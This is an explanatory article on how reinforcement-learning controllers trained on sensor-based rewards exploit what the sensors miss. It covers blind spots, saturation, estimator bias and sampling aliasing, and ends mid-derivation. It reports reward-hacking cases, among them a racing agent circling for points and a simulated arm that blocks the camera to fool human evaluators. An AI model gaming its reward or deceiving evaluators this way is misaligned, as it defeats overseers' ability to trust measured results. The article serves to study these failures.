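# Reward Signals Built on Sensors, and How Learned Controllers Exploit What the Sensors Miss

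## How a controller is trained on measured reward

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. The engineer writes a rule that scores what happens, rather than specifying what the machine should do in each situation, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise the score. On a physical machine the score comes from instruments such as light sensors, cameras and contact switches, which register only part of what happens. The score can therefore rise because the machine has got better at its task, or because it has got better at producing the readings that good work normally produces. These two usually diverge because of ordinary decisions about what to measure and when.

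### A robot that follows a line

A line follower is about the simplest machine that has all the parts needed to train a controller on measured reward. Coelho and Gonçalves built one from a Lego kit at the University of Évora and describe it in *NXT MindStorms e Aprendizagem por Reforço*. It has a programmable brick, two motors, and two light sensors side by side at the front, and it follows a dark path drawn on white card. Each sensor shines a red light at the floor and measures the reflection, which is enough to tell the path from the card.

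The *plant* is whatever the controller acts on, here the robot's body together with the card under it. The plant's *state*, written $s$, is everything about it that bears on what happens next: where the robot stands, which way it points, how fast its wheels turn, how much charge is left in the battery. The controller has no access to any of that. It gets two readings, each of them "line" or "no line", and so one of four possible *observations*: both sensors on the line, only the left, only the right, or neither. (Coelho and Gonçalves call these four combinations states. That is common usage and mostly harmless, but here the difference matters, because a great many positions on the card give the same pair of readings.)

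An *action* is something the controller can make the plant do. This robot has four actions: forward, backward, turn left, and turn right. The *controller*, or policy in reinforcement learning, is the rule that turns observations into actions. With four observations and four actions, the rule fits in a table of sixteen numbers.

The *reward* is a number that the training program computes at each step. Coelho and Gonçalves made it positive when both sensors are on the line, mildly negative when only one is, and strongly negative when both are off. Each step consists of reading the sensors, choosing an action, driving the motors, reading the sensors again, computing the reward, and adjusting the table. The time between one choice of action and the next is the *control period*. If it is 50 milliseconds, the controller acts twenty times a second, and an event that starts and finishes within one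 period may never affect the reward.

Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, a weighted sum of all the rewards to come:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth as much as an immediate one at $\gamma = 0.5$, and about a third as much at $\gamma = 0.9$. A robot that earned +1 at every step forever would have a return of 2 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

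Many tasks are divided into *episodes*, single runs from a starting position to some stopping condition. In the line-following task of *CRoSS* (2026), a suite of simulated robot tasks, an episode ends with a penalty as soon as the robot's camera loses the line. The Évora robot's task had no final state, so the robot kept running.

Coelho and Gonçalves trained their robot with Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989. Each entry $Q(o,a)$ in the table is an estimate of the return that follows from taking action $a$ after observation $o$. After every step the program corrects one entry:

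$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a) \,\right]$$

The term in brackets is the latest reward, plus the discounted estimate of the best that can follow from the new observation $o'$, minus the old estimate. If the step went better than estimated, the entry rises by a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference. The robot usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability it takes a random one, because otherwise it might never try a better action. Coelho and Gonçalves ran 27 combinations of learning rate, discount factor and exploration rate, twenty times each. The robot learned to follow the line in 85 steps on average with the best combination, and in 363 with the exploration rate at 0.9.

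That update uses only an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. It does not include the robot's position on the card or the designers' idea of what following a line means. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the aim of the method as receiving as much reward as possible while behaving, which does not require a good rule for situations the machine never meets.

### The two jobs of a sensor

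The light sensors on the Évora robot supply both input to the controller and the reward. These two uses can go wrong in different ways, which is easy to miss because the same sensors serve both.

Suppose the reward is computed from the picture taken by a camera above the card, and the light sensors are used only for steering. If the light sensors deteriorate, the robot wobbles and loses the line on bends, and the reward drops because the camera records these errors. Training still pushes the robot towards following the line, which it does about as well as its poor readings permit. The resulting controller is clumsy, and anyone who checks the score can see that it performs badly.

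Suppose instead that the light sensors work but the camera's software mistakes the edge of the card for the line. Once exploration has taken the robot to the edge a few times, training will teach it to run along the edge. Because its steering sensors work, it will do this very well and get an excellent score. Better steering sensors would only make it follow the edge more exactly.

So a fault in the readings that steer tends to lower the score, while a fault in the readings that pay can leave the score high, or raise it. An engineer who watches only the score will notice the clumsy robot and congratulate the other one. (Where a single instrument does both jobs, as at Évora, a single fault can cause both kinds of trouble at once.)

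### The true objective and the measured reward

Let $R(s)$ be the *true objective*, which is how good state $s$ of the plant is by the designers' standards, whether or not anything measures it. Let $h$ be the sensor, a function that takes the state and gives a reading, and let $g$ be the formula that turns the reading into a number. The *measured reward* is $g(h(s))$. Of these two quantities, training increases only the measured reward.

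In *CRoSS*, $h$ maps the robot's pose to the pixel coordinate of the line's left edge in an image 100 pixels wide. The main part of $g$ is highest when the edge is in the middle of the image and falls linearly towards the sides. For the Évora robot, $h$ gives a pair of yes-or-no readings and $g$ gives one of three reward levels.

The designers at Évora presumably wanted a robot that travels along the path, but their $g(h(s))$ has no term for travel. A robot that rolled a centimetre forward and a centimetre back on a straight stretch would keep both sensors on the line and receive the top reward at every step, just like a robot that drove the whole course. Coelho and Gonçalves report no such behaviour, and their robot would have had difficulty learning it, because its table has one row for "both sensors on the line" and the finished rule picks the same action there every time. A controller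 with some memory would not have that limitation.

The obvious fix is to reward speed. *Autonomous Control of a Line Follower Robot Using a Q-Learning Controller* (2020) uses a reward with three parts: correcting the error angle measured by the sensors, going fast, and recovering quickly from errors. But a robot that turns around and follows the track backwards can also be fast and well centred. That may be why an episode ends when the robot does this, as well as when it reaches the end of the path or loses the track.

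In principle, the measured and true objectives need not diverge, even when the sensors are limited. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, cite a known result that there is always some reward function, written purely in terms of actions and observations, whose maximisation is equivalent to maximising the true objective. This function uses every reading and action so far to calculate the probability of each possible state, then averages $R$ over those probabilities. A robot that rolled back and forth would gain nothing from such a reward, because its record of motor commands shows that it has gone nowhere. But the calculation needs a good model of the plant and the sensor, as well as a formula for $R$, and Amodei and colleagues say that the reward is often prohibitively hard to use in practice. Designers mostly write a simple $g$ on the current reading and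 hope that it is close enough.

### Why designers accept the substitute

Sometimes the true quantity is impractical to measure. For a robot that cleans an office, it might be how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training run, so, as Amodei and colleagues observe, training has to rely on signals that are easier to measure, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

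A reward that matches the task exactly is often *sparse*, meaning that it is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. An untrained controller acts more or less at random and may go a very long time without succeeding. Until it does, every reward is 0, so the controller can't learn which actions are better. Booth, Knox and colleagues report that experts usually replace the sparse reward with a *dense* one, which gives a little reward at every step, and that they design it by ad hoc trial and error. The tent-shaped reward for a centred line is dense in this sense. It gives the learner useful feedback from the first second, but it rewards something other than arrival.

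Sometimes no instrument measures the quantity, as with the shape of a crumpled cloth. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), which deals with deformable objects, treats estimating their state from sensors as noisy and hard to get working.

Simulation removes part of this difficulty. A simulator holds the plant's state as variables in memory, so a reward function can read the exact position of every object at every step. If the designers can write $R$ as a formula over those variables, they can train on $R$ itself, though they may still write the wrong formula. The values are exact only for the simulated plant, and accurate simulators are hard to build, so a controller trained this way can encounter conditions on the real machine that the simulator did not reproduce.

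A physical robot has no such memory to read. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) states that a robot learning in the real world has to get both its state information and its reward from its own sensors, and that the reward is exceptionally difficult to obtain for all but the simplest tasks. Laboratories have often got round this by adding instruments to the room, such as a motion-capture system to track positions, or a motion sensor on a door handle to measure how far the handle has turned and whether the door has opened. For an object in a robot's grip, researchers sometimes use the gripper's position instead of measuring the object's, which is accurate as long as the gripper is holding the object.

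Zhu and colleagues wanted to avoid such additions. They used pictures of the finished task to train a classifier to tell success from failure, so $g$ became a neural network applied to the robot's observations. In one simulated test, a three-fingered hand had to move an object to a target pose. When the hand observed the exact state and the scene was reset between attempts, it needed about 200,000 samples of experience with the simulator's true reward and about 700,000 with the classifier's reward. This comparison covers training time on one task and does not measure how often the classifier rewarded the wrong outcome.

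The line follower in *CRoSS* exists only in a simulator, which must hold the robot's true position, but its reward comes from the simulated camera. The same reward formula could therefore run on a real robot. However, the reward is also limited to what the camera can measure, as it would be on a real robot.

Most of this will be familiar to control engineers, but with the sign reversed. They minimise a *cost*, such as the squared distance from the line summed over time, whereas reinforcement-learning researchers maximise a reward, which could be the negative of that sum. The same controller is best either way, and a measured cost can fall without the controller improving, just as a measured reward can rise.

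### Reward hacking and the boat race

*Reward hacking* means gaining measured reward at the expense of the true objective. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for much the same thing, behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Reward hacking is closely related to *Goodhart's law*, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

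*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the standard example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say that the point of the game is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal, and they put the game into an internal benchmark for racing.

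The trained boat turned in a wide circle in an isolated lagoon instead of finishing the race, repeatedly knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. It also caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way along the track. On average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players, and its score was higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

That last detail rules out lack of skill as the explanation, because even a perfect racer would have scored less than the circling boat. Krakovna and colleagues explain the result through *reward shaping*, which means rewarding steps on the way to a goal to make learning easier. The targets acted as shaping rewards and changed which behaviour earned the most. Shaping avoids this problem when it is *potential-based*, meaning that each shaping reward equals the change in some fixed function of the state, adjusted for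 the discount factor, so that returning to the same state earns nothing overall. The CoastRunners targets gave their full reward on every lap. Krakovna and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the task specification and not to the learning algorithm, which maximised the reward it was given.

This example covers only one agent in one game, and a game is an easy setting for a reward function because the score is exact. In the notation above, $h$ was perfect because the game counted every target the boat hit. The whole error lay in $g$, the choice of what to reward. A robot with two light sensors can have that problem too, in addition to whatever its sensors miss.

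## What the reward's sensors cannot see

A working sensor can still miss something that matters. For example, a working thermometer measures the temperature only where it hangs.

### Two rooms and one thermometer

Take a building with two rooms, A and B, on a day when it is 5 °C outdoors. Each room has an electric heater, and a heater that draws $p$ kilowatts holds its room at $5 + 8p$ °C. The occupants want 21 °C in both rooms and don't want to waste electricity. There is a thermometer in room A and a meter on the electricity supply, but no thermometer in room B. So the engineer gives the controller this cost to minimise:

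$$(T_A - 21)^2 + 3.2\,(p_A + p_B)$$

The first term is the squared error in room A and the second is the price of electricity. Warming either room by one degree takes an eighth of a kilowatt, which adds 0.4 to the cost.

Heating room A lowers the cost until $2(T_A - 21) + 0.4 = 0$, which gives 20.8 °C and a heater drawing 1.975 kW. Every kilowatt used in room B adds 3.2 to the cost and changes nothing else in the formula, so the best amount is none, and room B stays at 5 °C.

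| | Only A heated | Both heated |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in A | 20.8 °C | 20.8 °C |
| Temperature in B | 5 °C | 20.8 °C |
| Electricity | 1.975 kW | 3.95 kW |
| Measured cost | 6.36 | 12.68 |
| Cost with B's error counted | 262.36 | 12.72 |

The last row adds $(T_B - 21)^2$, which the engineer would have included if room B had had a temperature sensor. Ignoring room B halves the measured cost compared with heating both rooms, but is about twenty times as bad when judged by what the occupants want. Longer training wouldn't help, because the controller has already found the exact minimum of the cost the engineer wrote.

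The controller lets room B go cold because the formula doesn't respond to B's temperature but does count the price of the electricity used to heat it. If electricity were free, every setting of B's heater would have the same measured cost. The controller would then have no reason to prefer a warm room or a cold one, and B's temperature would depend on accidents of training.

*Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an Interconnects blog post on real-world reinforcement learning, describes the general problem. Using a single reward number gives every omitted quantity a weight of 0, so the optimiser may drastically change an omitted quantity for a small gain in a counted one. Here the controller saves 6.32 in electricity but causes 256 in discomfort.

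### What counts as a blind spot

A *blind spot* is a difference that matters to the true objective but leaves the measured reward unchanged. In the notation used so far, with $R$ for the true objective, $h$ for the sensor and $g$ for the formula, two states $s$ and $s'$ lie in a blind spot when

$$g(h(s)) = g(h(s')) \quad \text{but} \quad R(s) \neq R(s').$$

Suppose both heaters run at 1.975 kW in two states, $s$ and $s'$. In $s$ the windows are shut and both rooms are at 20.8 °C. In $s'$ the window in B is open, so heat escapes and B is at 5 °C. The thermometer in A and the electricity meter give the same readings in both states, so the measured cost is 12.68 in both. The occupants' cost is 12.72 in $s$ and 268.68 in $s'$. The two columns of the table are not such a pair, because their measured costs differ.

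The tie can arise in the sensor or in the formula, and the repair depends on which. If $h(s) = h(s')$, as with the open window, no formula applied to the current readings can separate the two states, so the engineer needs another instrument or some use of past readings. If the readings differ but $g$ turns them into the same number, the engineer can fix the formula instead. For example, if room B had had a thermometer connected only to a display on the wall, the measured cost would have had the same blind spot, but the engineer could have fixed it with a line of code.

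The definition extends to whole trajectories. Two trajectories lie in a blind spot if they earn the same measured reward at every step but differ in true value. Some faults exist only at this level. The line follower that shuffles back and forth is in a good position at every instant, but it keeps returning to the same few positions.

A sensor leaves out nearly everything about a plant, but most of the omissions are harmless. For example, the measured cost doesn't include the colour of the walls in room B, but neither does the true objective. Even when an omitted quantity matters to the true objective, leaving it out may do no damage if the controller can't influence it or if it stays stable without being controlled. Control theory has a precise test for this kind of stability.

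### Observability, detectability and the unmeasured unstable mode

Interconnects complains that modern reinforcement learning all but ignores its relatives in control theory, observability among them. The neglected ideas fit this problem well. Consider a linear plant, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the current action:

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k), \qquad y(k) = C\,x(k)$$

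Here $x$ is the list of state variables, $u$ the list of actions, $y$ the list of outputs, and $k$ counts the steps. The plant is *observable* through $y$ if a finite record of outputs and actions determines the state at the start of the record. It is *detectable* if whatever the record leaves undetermined dies away on its own. Detectability is weaker, and is often all an engineer needs. For example, a closed cupboard with no thermometer drifts towards room temperature, so an error about its starting temperature soon stops mattering.

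Engineers usually ask these questions about the sensors a controller uses to steer. They can also ask them about the quantities in the cost function, and the answers may be quite different.

The standard case is the *linear-quadratic* controller, which minimises the sum over time of the squared outputs $y$ plus the squared actions $u$. A textbook theorem guarantees that the optimal controller stabilises the plant if two conditions hold: some controller could stabilise it, and the plant is detectable through the outputs in the cost. Take away detectability and the guarantee goes. A plant with two separate variables is enough to show this:

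$$x_1(k+1) = 0.9\,x_1(k) + u_1(k), \qquad x_2(k+1) = 1.1\,x_2(k) + u_2(k)$$

Let the cost be the sum of $x_1^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2$ over all steps, with $x_2$ left out. Any use of $u_2$ adds to the cost and can't reduce it, so the optimal $u_2$ is zero at every step. What remains is

$$x_2(k+1) = 1.1\,x_2(k).$$

This is an *unstable mode*, a part of the plant's state that grows if nothing acts on it. After 50 steps $x_2$ is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, times its starting value, and the growth has added nothing to the measured cost. Even with a perfect sensor for $x_2$ and a strong motor to correct it, the controller does nothing, because that is optimal under the measured cost. In a real machine the growth stops when something overheats or breaks, and only then might the damage affect $x_1$ and therefore the cost.

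The outcome changes abruptly as soon as $x_2$ enters the cost. With $x_2^2$ included at a weight of 1, the optimal controller shrinks $x_2$ to about 40 per cent of its size at each step. With an arbitrarily small positive weight, it still shrinks $x_2$ to about $1/1.1$, or 91 per cent, of its size at each step. At a weight of exactly zero, $x_2$ grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step. The jump occurs because the cost is summed over infinitely many steps. With any positive weight, a growing $x_2$ would make the total infinite, so the optimal controller has to act on $x_2$ despite the cost of control.

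Reinforcement learning tends to lose this protection, because its sums usually discount later terms or stop after a fixed number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.8, the square of an untouched $x_2$ grows by a factor of 1.21 at each step while the discount multiplies it by 0.8. The product is 0.968, so the total penalty for letting $x_2$ grow is finite. If the weight on $x_2$ is small enough, the optimal controller lets it grow at very nearly the full 10 per cent a step. Episodes of fixed length have a similar effect, because the sum stops before the growth adds much to it.

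Passing the detectability test is not enough either, as the two rooms show. Room B settles at the outdoor temperature by itself, so the plant is detectable through the thermometer in room A, but the occupants of B are still cold. Detectability rules out unmeasured growth, but it doesn't depend on whether the system settles in a state anyone wants.

Full observability doesn't guarantee that the controller will heat both rooms. Suppose the wall between the rooms leaks, so that each kilowatt in one room also warms the other by 0.8 °C. An open window in B now lowers the reading in A, and an engineer with a good model could work out B's temperature from A's thermometer and the heater settings. The reward now depends slightly on what happens in B, but the heater settings that maximize it barely change. A kilowatt in B costs the same as a kilowatt in A but warms A only a tenth as much, so the controller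 still leaves B's heater off, and B rises to 6.6 °C on leaked heat.

### Six ways for a sensor to fall short

The thermometer missing from room B is a failure of coverage, meaning that no instrument measures the quantity at all. In a popular anecdote, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for triggering its bumper switches. It reportedly learned to drive backwards, because the bumpers were all at the front and collisions at the back incurred no penalty. The mechanism is plausible, but there is no published experiment to check the story against.

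A related case is better documented. *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) describes running the learning algorithm Sarsa on board an autonomous Mindstorms robot, which was given two learning tasks. In the case usually retold from that work, the robot was supposed to stay on a marked path. Its three actions were forward, left and right, so the researchers expected it to go forward and turn where the path turned. Instead, it learned to move slowly backwards in a zigzag by alternating two composite actions. This let it go up and down the straight first part of the path, collecting reward for being on the path without ever attempting a bend.

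This is close to the back-and-forth shuffle that the reward at Évora would have permitted, even though Vamplew's robot had no reverse action. The sensors could detect whether the robot was on the path but not how far along it had moved, so a reward based purely on position was infeasible. The fix was an extra reward for choosing the forward action. This is still a substitute for rewarding progress, since it rewards only the command, but it is a more useful one.

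**Viewpoint.** A camera records a flat image, so two objects on the same line of sight can appear to touch even when one is well in front of the other. *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post by Krakovna and colleagues, describes a 2017 grasping task in which human judgements supplied the reward. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so it appeared to the evaluators to be grasping the object.

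Here $h$ is a chain in which a camera produced the picture, a person judged it, and a learned model turned such judgements into a reward. With a view from the side, the person could easily have told a real grasp from a false one. The blind spot therefore came from the camera, and careful judging couldn't remove it. The tie in measured reward is the same whether or not putting a hand in front of a camera counts as tampering with it. Unlike the vacuum cleaner case, this one is published, but it took place in simulation.

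A sensor can be accurate and still measure the wrong part of an object. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Random exploration almost never stacks a brick, so they added shaping rewards. In the published version, the arm earned 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for a finished stack. According to their table of rewards, a brick can be at that height only if the arm is holding it.

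While designing the rewards, researchers found that the arm flipped the brick over because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point. According to the DeepMind post, that point was on the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise by turning the brick upside down, without grasping it. One reader asked why the arm didn't then set the inverted brick on top of the other one to raise the face further. The reply from the post's side was that the reward was a fixed amount for getting the face above 3 cm. The post had described this loosely. Flipping the brick therefore earned the same reward as lifting it, and was easier.

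This example is particularly clean because the reward's blind spot came purely from the choice of which quantity to measure. The controller received the position and orientation of both bricks at every step, which was enough to tell a flipped brick from a lifted one, and the simulator could have supplied other measurements for the reward.

An episode lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds each, so at the published reward rates a brick flipped at the very start would have earned at most $0.25 \times 150 = 37.5$. Controllers that stacked reliably scored over 100. If the rates were similar when the flipping occurred, flipping earned less measured reward than stacking, whereas the circling boat outscored every racer that followed the course as intended. Flipping was easy to reach on the way to stacking, but a learner that stops there may never learn to stack. Popov and colleagues give the incident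 one sentence and some video, without saying how many runs ended this way.

**Saturation.** Most instruments have a top reading. Suppose a gripper's force gauge goes up to 50 newtons, and the reward subtracts something for every newton it registers, to stop the gripper from crushing what it holds. This works up to 50 newtons, but above that the penalty is constant, so a squeeze of 200 newtons is penalised no more than one of 50. If a firmer grip also means fewer dropped objects, the measured reward favours crushing.

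A reward formula can saturate as well. In 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute reported on a simulated bicycle that they had rewarded for driving towards a goal, with the reward cut off at zero when it drove away. The learned rider went round in circles of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point, collecting reward on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half. Circles of a certain size are also very stable on a bicycle, which probably contributed to the behaviour.

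**Resolution.** A sensor with coarse steps gives the same reading for everything between two steps. The light sensors at Évora reported "line" or "no line", so a robot in the middle of the line and a robot about to leave it could earn the same reward. A depth sensor that measures distance along five rays, spread evenly over a 90-degree field of view, leaves 22.5 degrees between neighbouring rays. One metre away, that gap is about 39 cm wide, easily enough to miss a table leg. With fifty rays, the gap is about 3 cm. If a robot's collision penalty came from such a sensor, the robot could reduce the penalty by approaching some obstacles between the rays.

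Suppose that a bias makes the thermometer in room A read 3 degrees too high. The controller still drives the reading to 20.8, so the room settles at 17.8 °C. The heater uses less electricity, and the measured cost drops from 6.36 to 5.16 even though the room is colder.

A constant bias like this shifts the target, but it isn't strictly a blind spot, because the measured cost still changes when room A gets colder or warmer. Biases that depend on the controller's own behaviour are more dangerous. Many robots have no direct measurement of their speed and rely on a *state estimator*, a program that calculates unmeasured quantities from other readings and assumptions about the machine. A wheeled robot's estimator may calculate speed from the turns of the wheels, on the assumption that they don't slip. If the reward is based on estimated speed, the robot gets as much reward for spinning its wheels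 on the spot as for driving forward. A walking robot has the same weakness if its estimator assumes that a planted foot stays put. The assumption has become part of $h$, and it held when the engineers tested the estimator because no controller was then being rewarded for violating it.

The published evidence for these six kinds is uneven. The arguments for instrument saturation, resolution and exploited estimators rest here on arithmetic and on how the devices work. The bicycle, the brick and the grasping hand all come from simulation, and Vamplew's is the only physical robot among these cases with a publication behind it. This evidence doesn't show how often blind spots cause trouble on working machines, but that doesn't cast doubt on the mechanism, since the two-room result follows from algebra.

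### Noise, weights and missing information

Several other faults look like blind spots from a distance, and each needs a different remedy.

*Noise* is random scatter in a reading. Put a poor thermometer in room A, one that is right on average and typically wrong by a degree either way. The expected squared error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(T_A + \varepsilon - 21)^2\right] = (T_A - 21)^2 + \sigma^2,$$

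where $\varepsilon$ is the random error and $\sigma$ its typical size, here 1. The noise adds 1 to the average cost at every temperature, so the minimum stays at 20.8 °C. Learning takes longer and ends in the same place. Averaging a thousand readings would remove nearly all the scatter, whereas averaging a thousand readings from room A reveals nothing about an open window in room B. (Noise is this innocent only when its size doesn't depend on what the controller does. If some conditions give steadier readings than others, a squared cost favours the steady ones, whether or not the occupants do.)

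*Wrong weights* are harder to distinguish from blind spots because, strictly under the definition above, they produce blind spots too. If a reward gives equal weight to two things when one matters five times as much, some pairs of states will have the same measured reward but different true values, because a loss of one thing exactly cancels a gain in the other. Changing one quantity that matters while holding everything else fixed distinguishes the two cases. The measured reward stays the same if the quantity is in a blind spot, but changes by the wrong amount if the quantity has the wrong weight.

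If room B has a thermometer and $(T_B - 21)^2$ is added to the cost with a weight of 0.01, the controller still leaves B's heater off. At 5 °C, warming B by one degree reduces the error term by about 0.32 but adds 0.4 for electricity. Room B is exactly as cold as it was without the thermometer, so nobody could tell the two faults apart from behaviour alone. But the cold room now adds 2.56 to the measured cost, so the logs contain a trace of the fault. The engineer can also fix it by raising the weight, which is impossible without the thermometer because the cost then has no term for B's temperature. Heating B becomes worthwhile once the weight exceeds 0.0125, and at 0.1 the room settles at 19 °C.

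Popov and colleagues ran into both faults in the same project. Besides flipping the brick, the arm sometimes kept hold of it instead of stacking it. Every reward term measured what it was supposed to measure, but the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began, so the arm would have had to go through a dip in reward to stack the brick.

In the remaining case, the reward is sound but the controller lacks information. A study of drag provides an example. Fluid flowing past a blunt body peels off in swirls, alternately from the top and the bottom, and this vortex shedding increases the drag. In *Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated a square body in a slow two-dimensional flow, with two small jets near its rear edges that could blow or suck. They trained controllers to suppress the swirls using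 the jets. They scored the results on a scale where 0 per cent is the drag with no control and 100 per cent is the full reduction available from a flow without shedding.

With 64 pressure sensors in the wake behind the body, the controller achieved 102 per cent. A real vehicle can't carry sensors in the air behind it, so all 64 were moved to the body's rear face, where a controller that used only the latest readings achieved 56 per cent. Adding a memory of the last 27 steps, about two cycles of shedding, raised this to 67 per cent when the memory held only past pressures, and to 97 per cent when it also held the controller's own past actions.

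A controller with memory did as well using two sensors as it did using 64. One of the two was in the upper half of the rear face and the other was in the lower half. A single sensor gave 19.79 per cent less drag reduction on average.

The reward was the power saved through lower drag minus the power the jets used. The simulator computed the drag from the forces over the whole body, however many sensors the controller had, so the reward had no blind spot like the one in room B. Controllers with too little information therefore scored poorly, like the line follower with failing steering sensors. The memoryless controller with sensors on the rear face ended training with a reward of 21.87 per episode, against 37.72 for the one with sensors in the wake.

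The same hardware could produce a blind spot. Outside a simulator, total drag is not automatically available, and Xia and colleagues found that higher pressure on the rear face goes with lower drag. An engineer might reasonably use one pressure sensor as a stand-in for drag and reward the controller for raising its reading. The reward would then not reflect the jets' effect on pressure elsewhere on the rear face, so it could be high even if total drag had not fallen.

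They explain the one-sensor result by a loss of symmetry. Before control starts, the pressures at the two positions are mirror images, so anyone examining those records would conclude that the second sensor was redundant. Once the jets are working, the symmetry breaks and the two readings no longer correlate. The same could happen to sensors that supply a reward. One reading can look like a safe substitute for another in data recorded before control starts, and the relation can fail as soon as a controller acts on the plant.

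How much a lack of information must cost is something one can calculate. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derive a ceiling on the reward that any controller can achieve with a given sensor, however large its neural network and however long its training. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the ceiling depends on two numbers. One is $q$, the best expected reward available to a controller that ignores its sensor. The other is $I$, the mutual information between reading and state, which measures how much a reading reveals about the state. The achievable reward is at most the largest $p$ for which

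$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le I.$$

Suppose a robot succeeds half the time without using its sensor, and the sensor supplies 0.1 nats of information. The largest $p$ is then about 0.72, so no controller using that sensor can succeed at that task more than about 72 per cent of the time.

How much a poor sensor limits a robot's reward depends on the task. In one example from Majumdar and colleagues, a robot starts somewhere in a short corridor with a goal and a pit of lava, and moving left, right, right reaches the goal from every possible starting place. That fixed sequence earns an average of 3.425 over five steps. The calculated ceiling with a sensor that returns pure guesswork is 3.5, so the robot loses very little reward by being blind. The sensor matters more in their obstacle avoidance example, where a robot chose among ten manoeuvres to get past six randomly placed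 cylinders and earned 1 if it avoided a collision and 0 if it didn't. With a five-ray depth sensor, the ceiling was 0.79, at 95 per cent confidence. A neural network with a fifty-ray sensor reached about 0.86, which shows that the finer sensor is better for this task and that no improvement in the controller could make up for the coarser one.

These ceilings apply to reward defined on the true state, in which every collision counts whether or not a ray hit the obstacle, but they don't limit a reward computed from the sensor itself. If a robot with the five-ray sensor reported 95 per cent of its runs as free of collisions, and the model of its sensor and surroundings was right, its reward would probably be counting some collisions as clean runs.

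## Rewards read only at sampling instants

A *sampling artefact* is a gap between measured reward and true objective that arises because readings are taken only at certain instants, or because a simulator advances in finite time steps. For example, a thermometer may be in the right room and accurate over its full range, but if the controller reads it only once an hour, the reward leaves out any temperature spike that rises and falls between readings.

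### Sampling, holding and aliasing

A digital controller reads its sensors and chooses an action once every $T$ seconds, the control period. It usually holds that action constant until the next reading, which engineers call a *zero-order hold*. The plant keeps changing between readings, and the length of the control period depends on the application. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin, 2014) mentions clinical trials of blood-glucose control in which the patient could receive insulin only every 30 minutes. *Learning Min-norm Stabilizing Control Laws for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues, 2020) discusses a family of stabilising controllers, used on walking robots and other machines, that often need more than a thousand updates a second on real hardware.

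Reinforcement learning normally uses the same timetable for the reward. In the learning problem that Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, set up, for instance, the learner observes the state only at whole multiples of the sampling interval, and the reward at each step depends on the state and action at that instant. Write $x(t)$ for the state at time $t$ and $u_n$ for the action during interval $n$. Training then increases a sum of terms like the one on the left, whereas the designers usually care about the average on the right:

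$$r(x(nT),\,u_n) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{T}\int_{nT}^{(n+1)T} r(x(t),\,u_n)\,dt$$

The reward computed from samples nearly equals the reward accumulated in continuous time if the plant barely moves between samples. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Ouyang and Zhang, 2025) proves a version of this for plants with random disturbances and sufficiently smooth equations. The bias in a reward estimated from discrete samples is of the order of the time step, so halving a short step roughly halves the bias. This result describes what happens as steps get short, so it is little help when the plant can complete a whole movement between two readings.

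When a sensor is read only at intervals, a fast motion can produce the same samples as a slow one, or as no motion at all. This is called *aliasing*. For example, if a fan with one painted blade turns 20 times a second and a camera takes a picture every 50 milliseconds, the blade is in the same place in every picture. At 21 turns a second, the blade is a twentieth of a turn further on in each picture, so the fan appears to turn once a second. At 19, it appears to turn backwards once a second. By the sampling theorem, evenly spaced readings rule out aliasing only if there are more than two per cycle of the fastest motion present.

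### An oscillation that reads as zero

Suppose a motor pushes with strength $u$, anywhere from 0 to 1, on a mechanism mounted on a spring. Let $y$ be the deflection. Without friction,

$$y'' + \omega^2 y = \omega^2 u.$$

If the push built up very slowly, the deflection would simply follow it, with $y = u$. A sudden push makes the mechanism overshoot and swing. The engineer wants a strong push and little deflection, so the reward is $u - y^2$. The controller reads $y$ once every $T$ seconds, and it so happens that $\omega T = 2\pi$, meaning that the mechanism completes exactly one swing per control period. (With a control period of 50 milliseconds, that is 20 swings a second.)

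Starting from rest with $u = 1$, the deflection is

$$y(t) = 1 - \cos(2\pi t / T).$$

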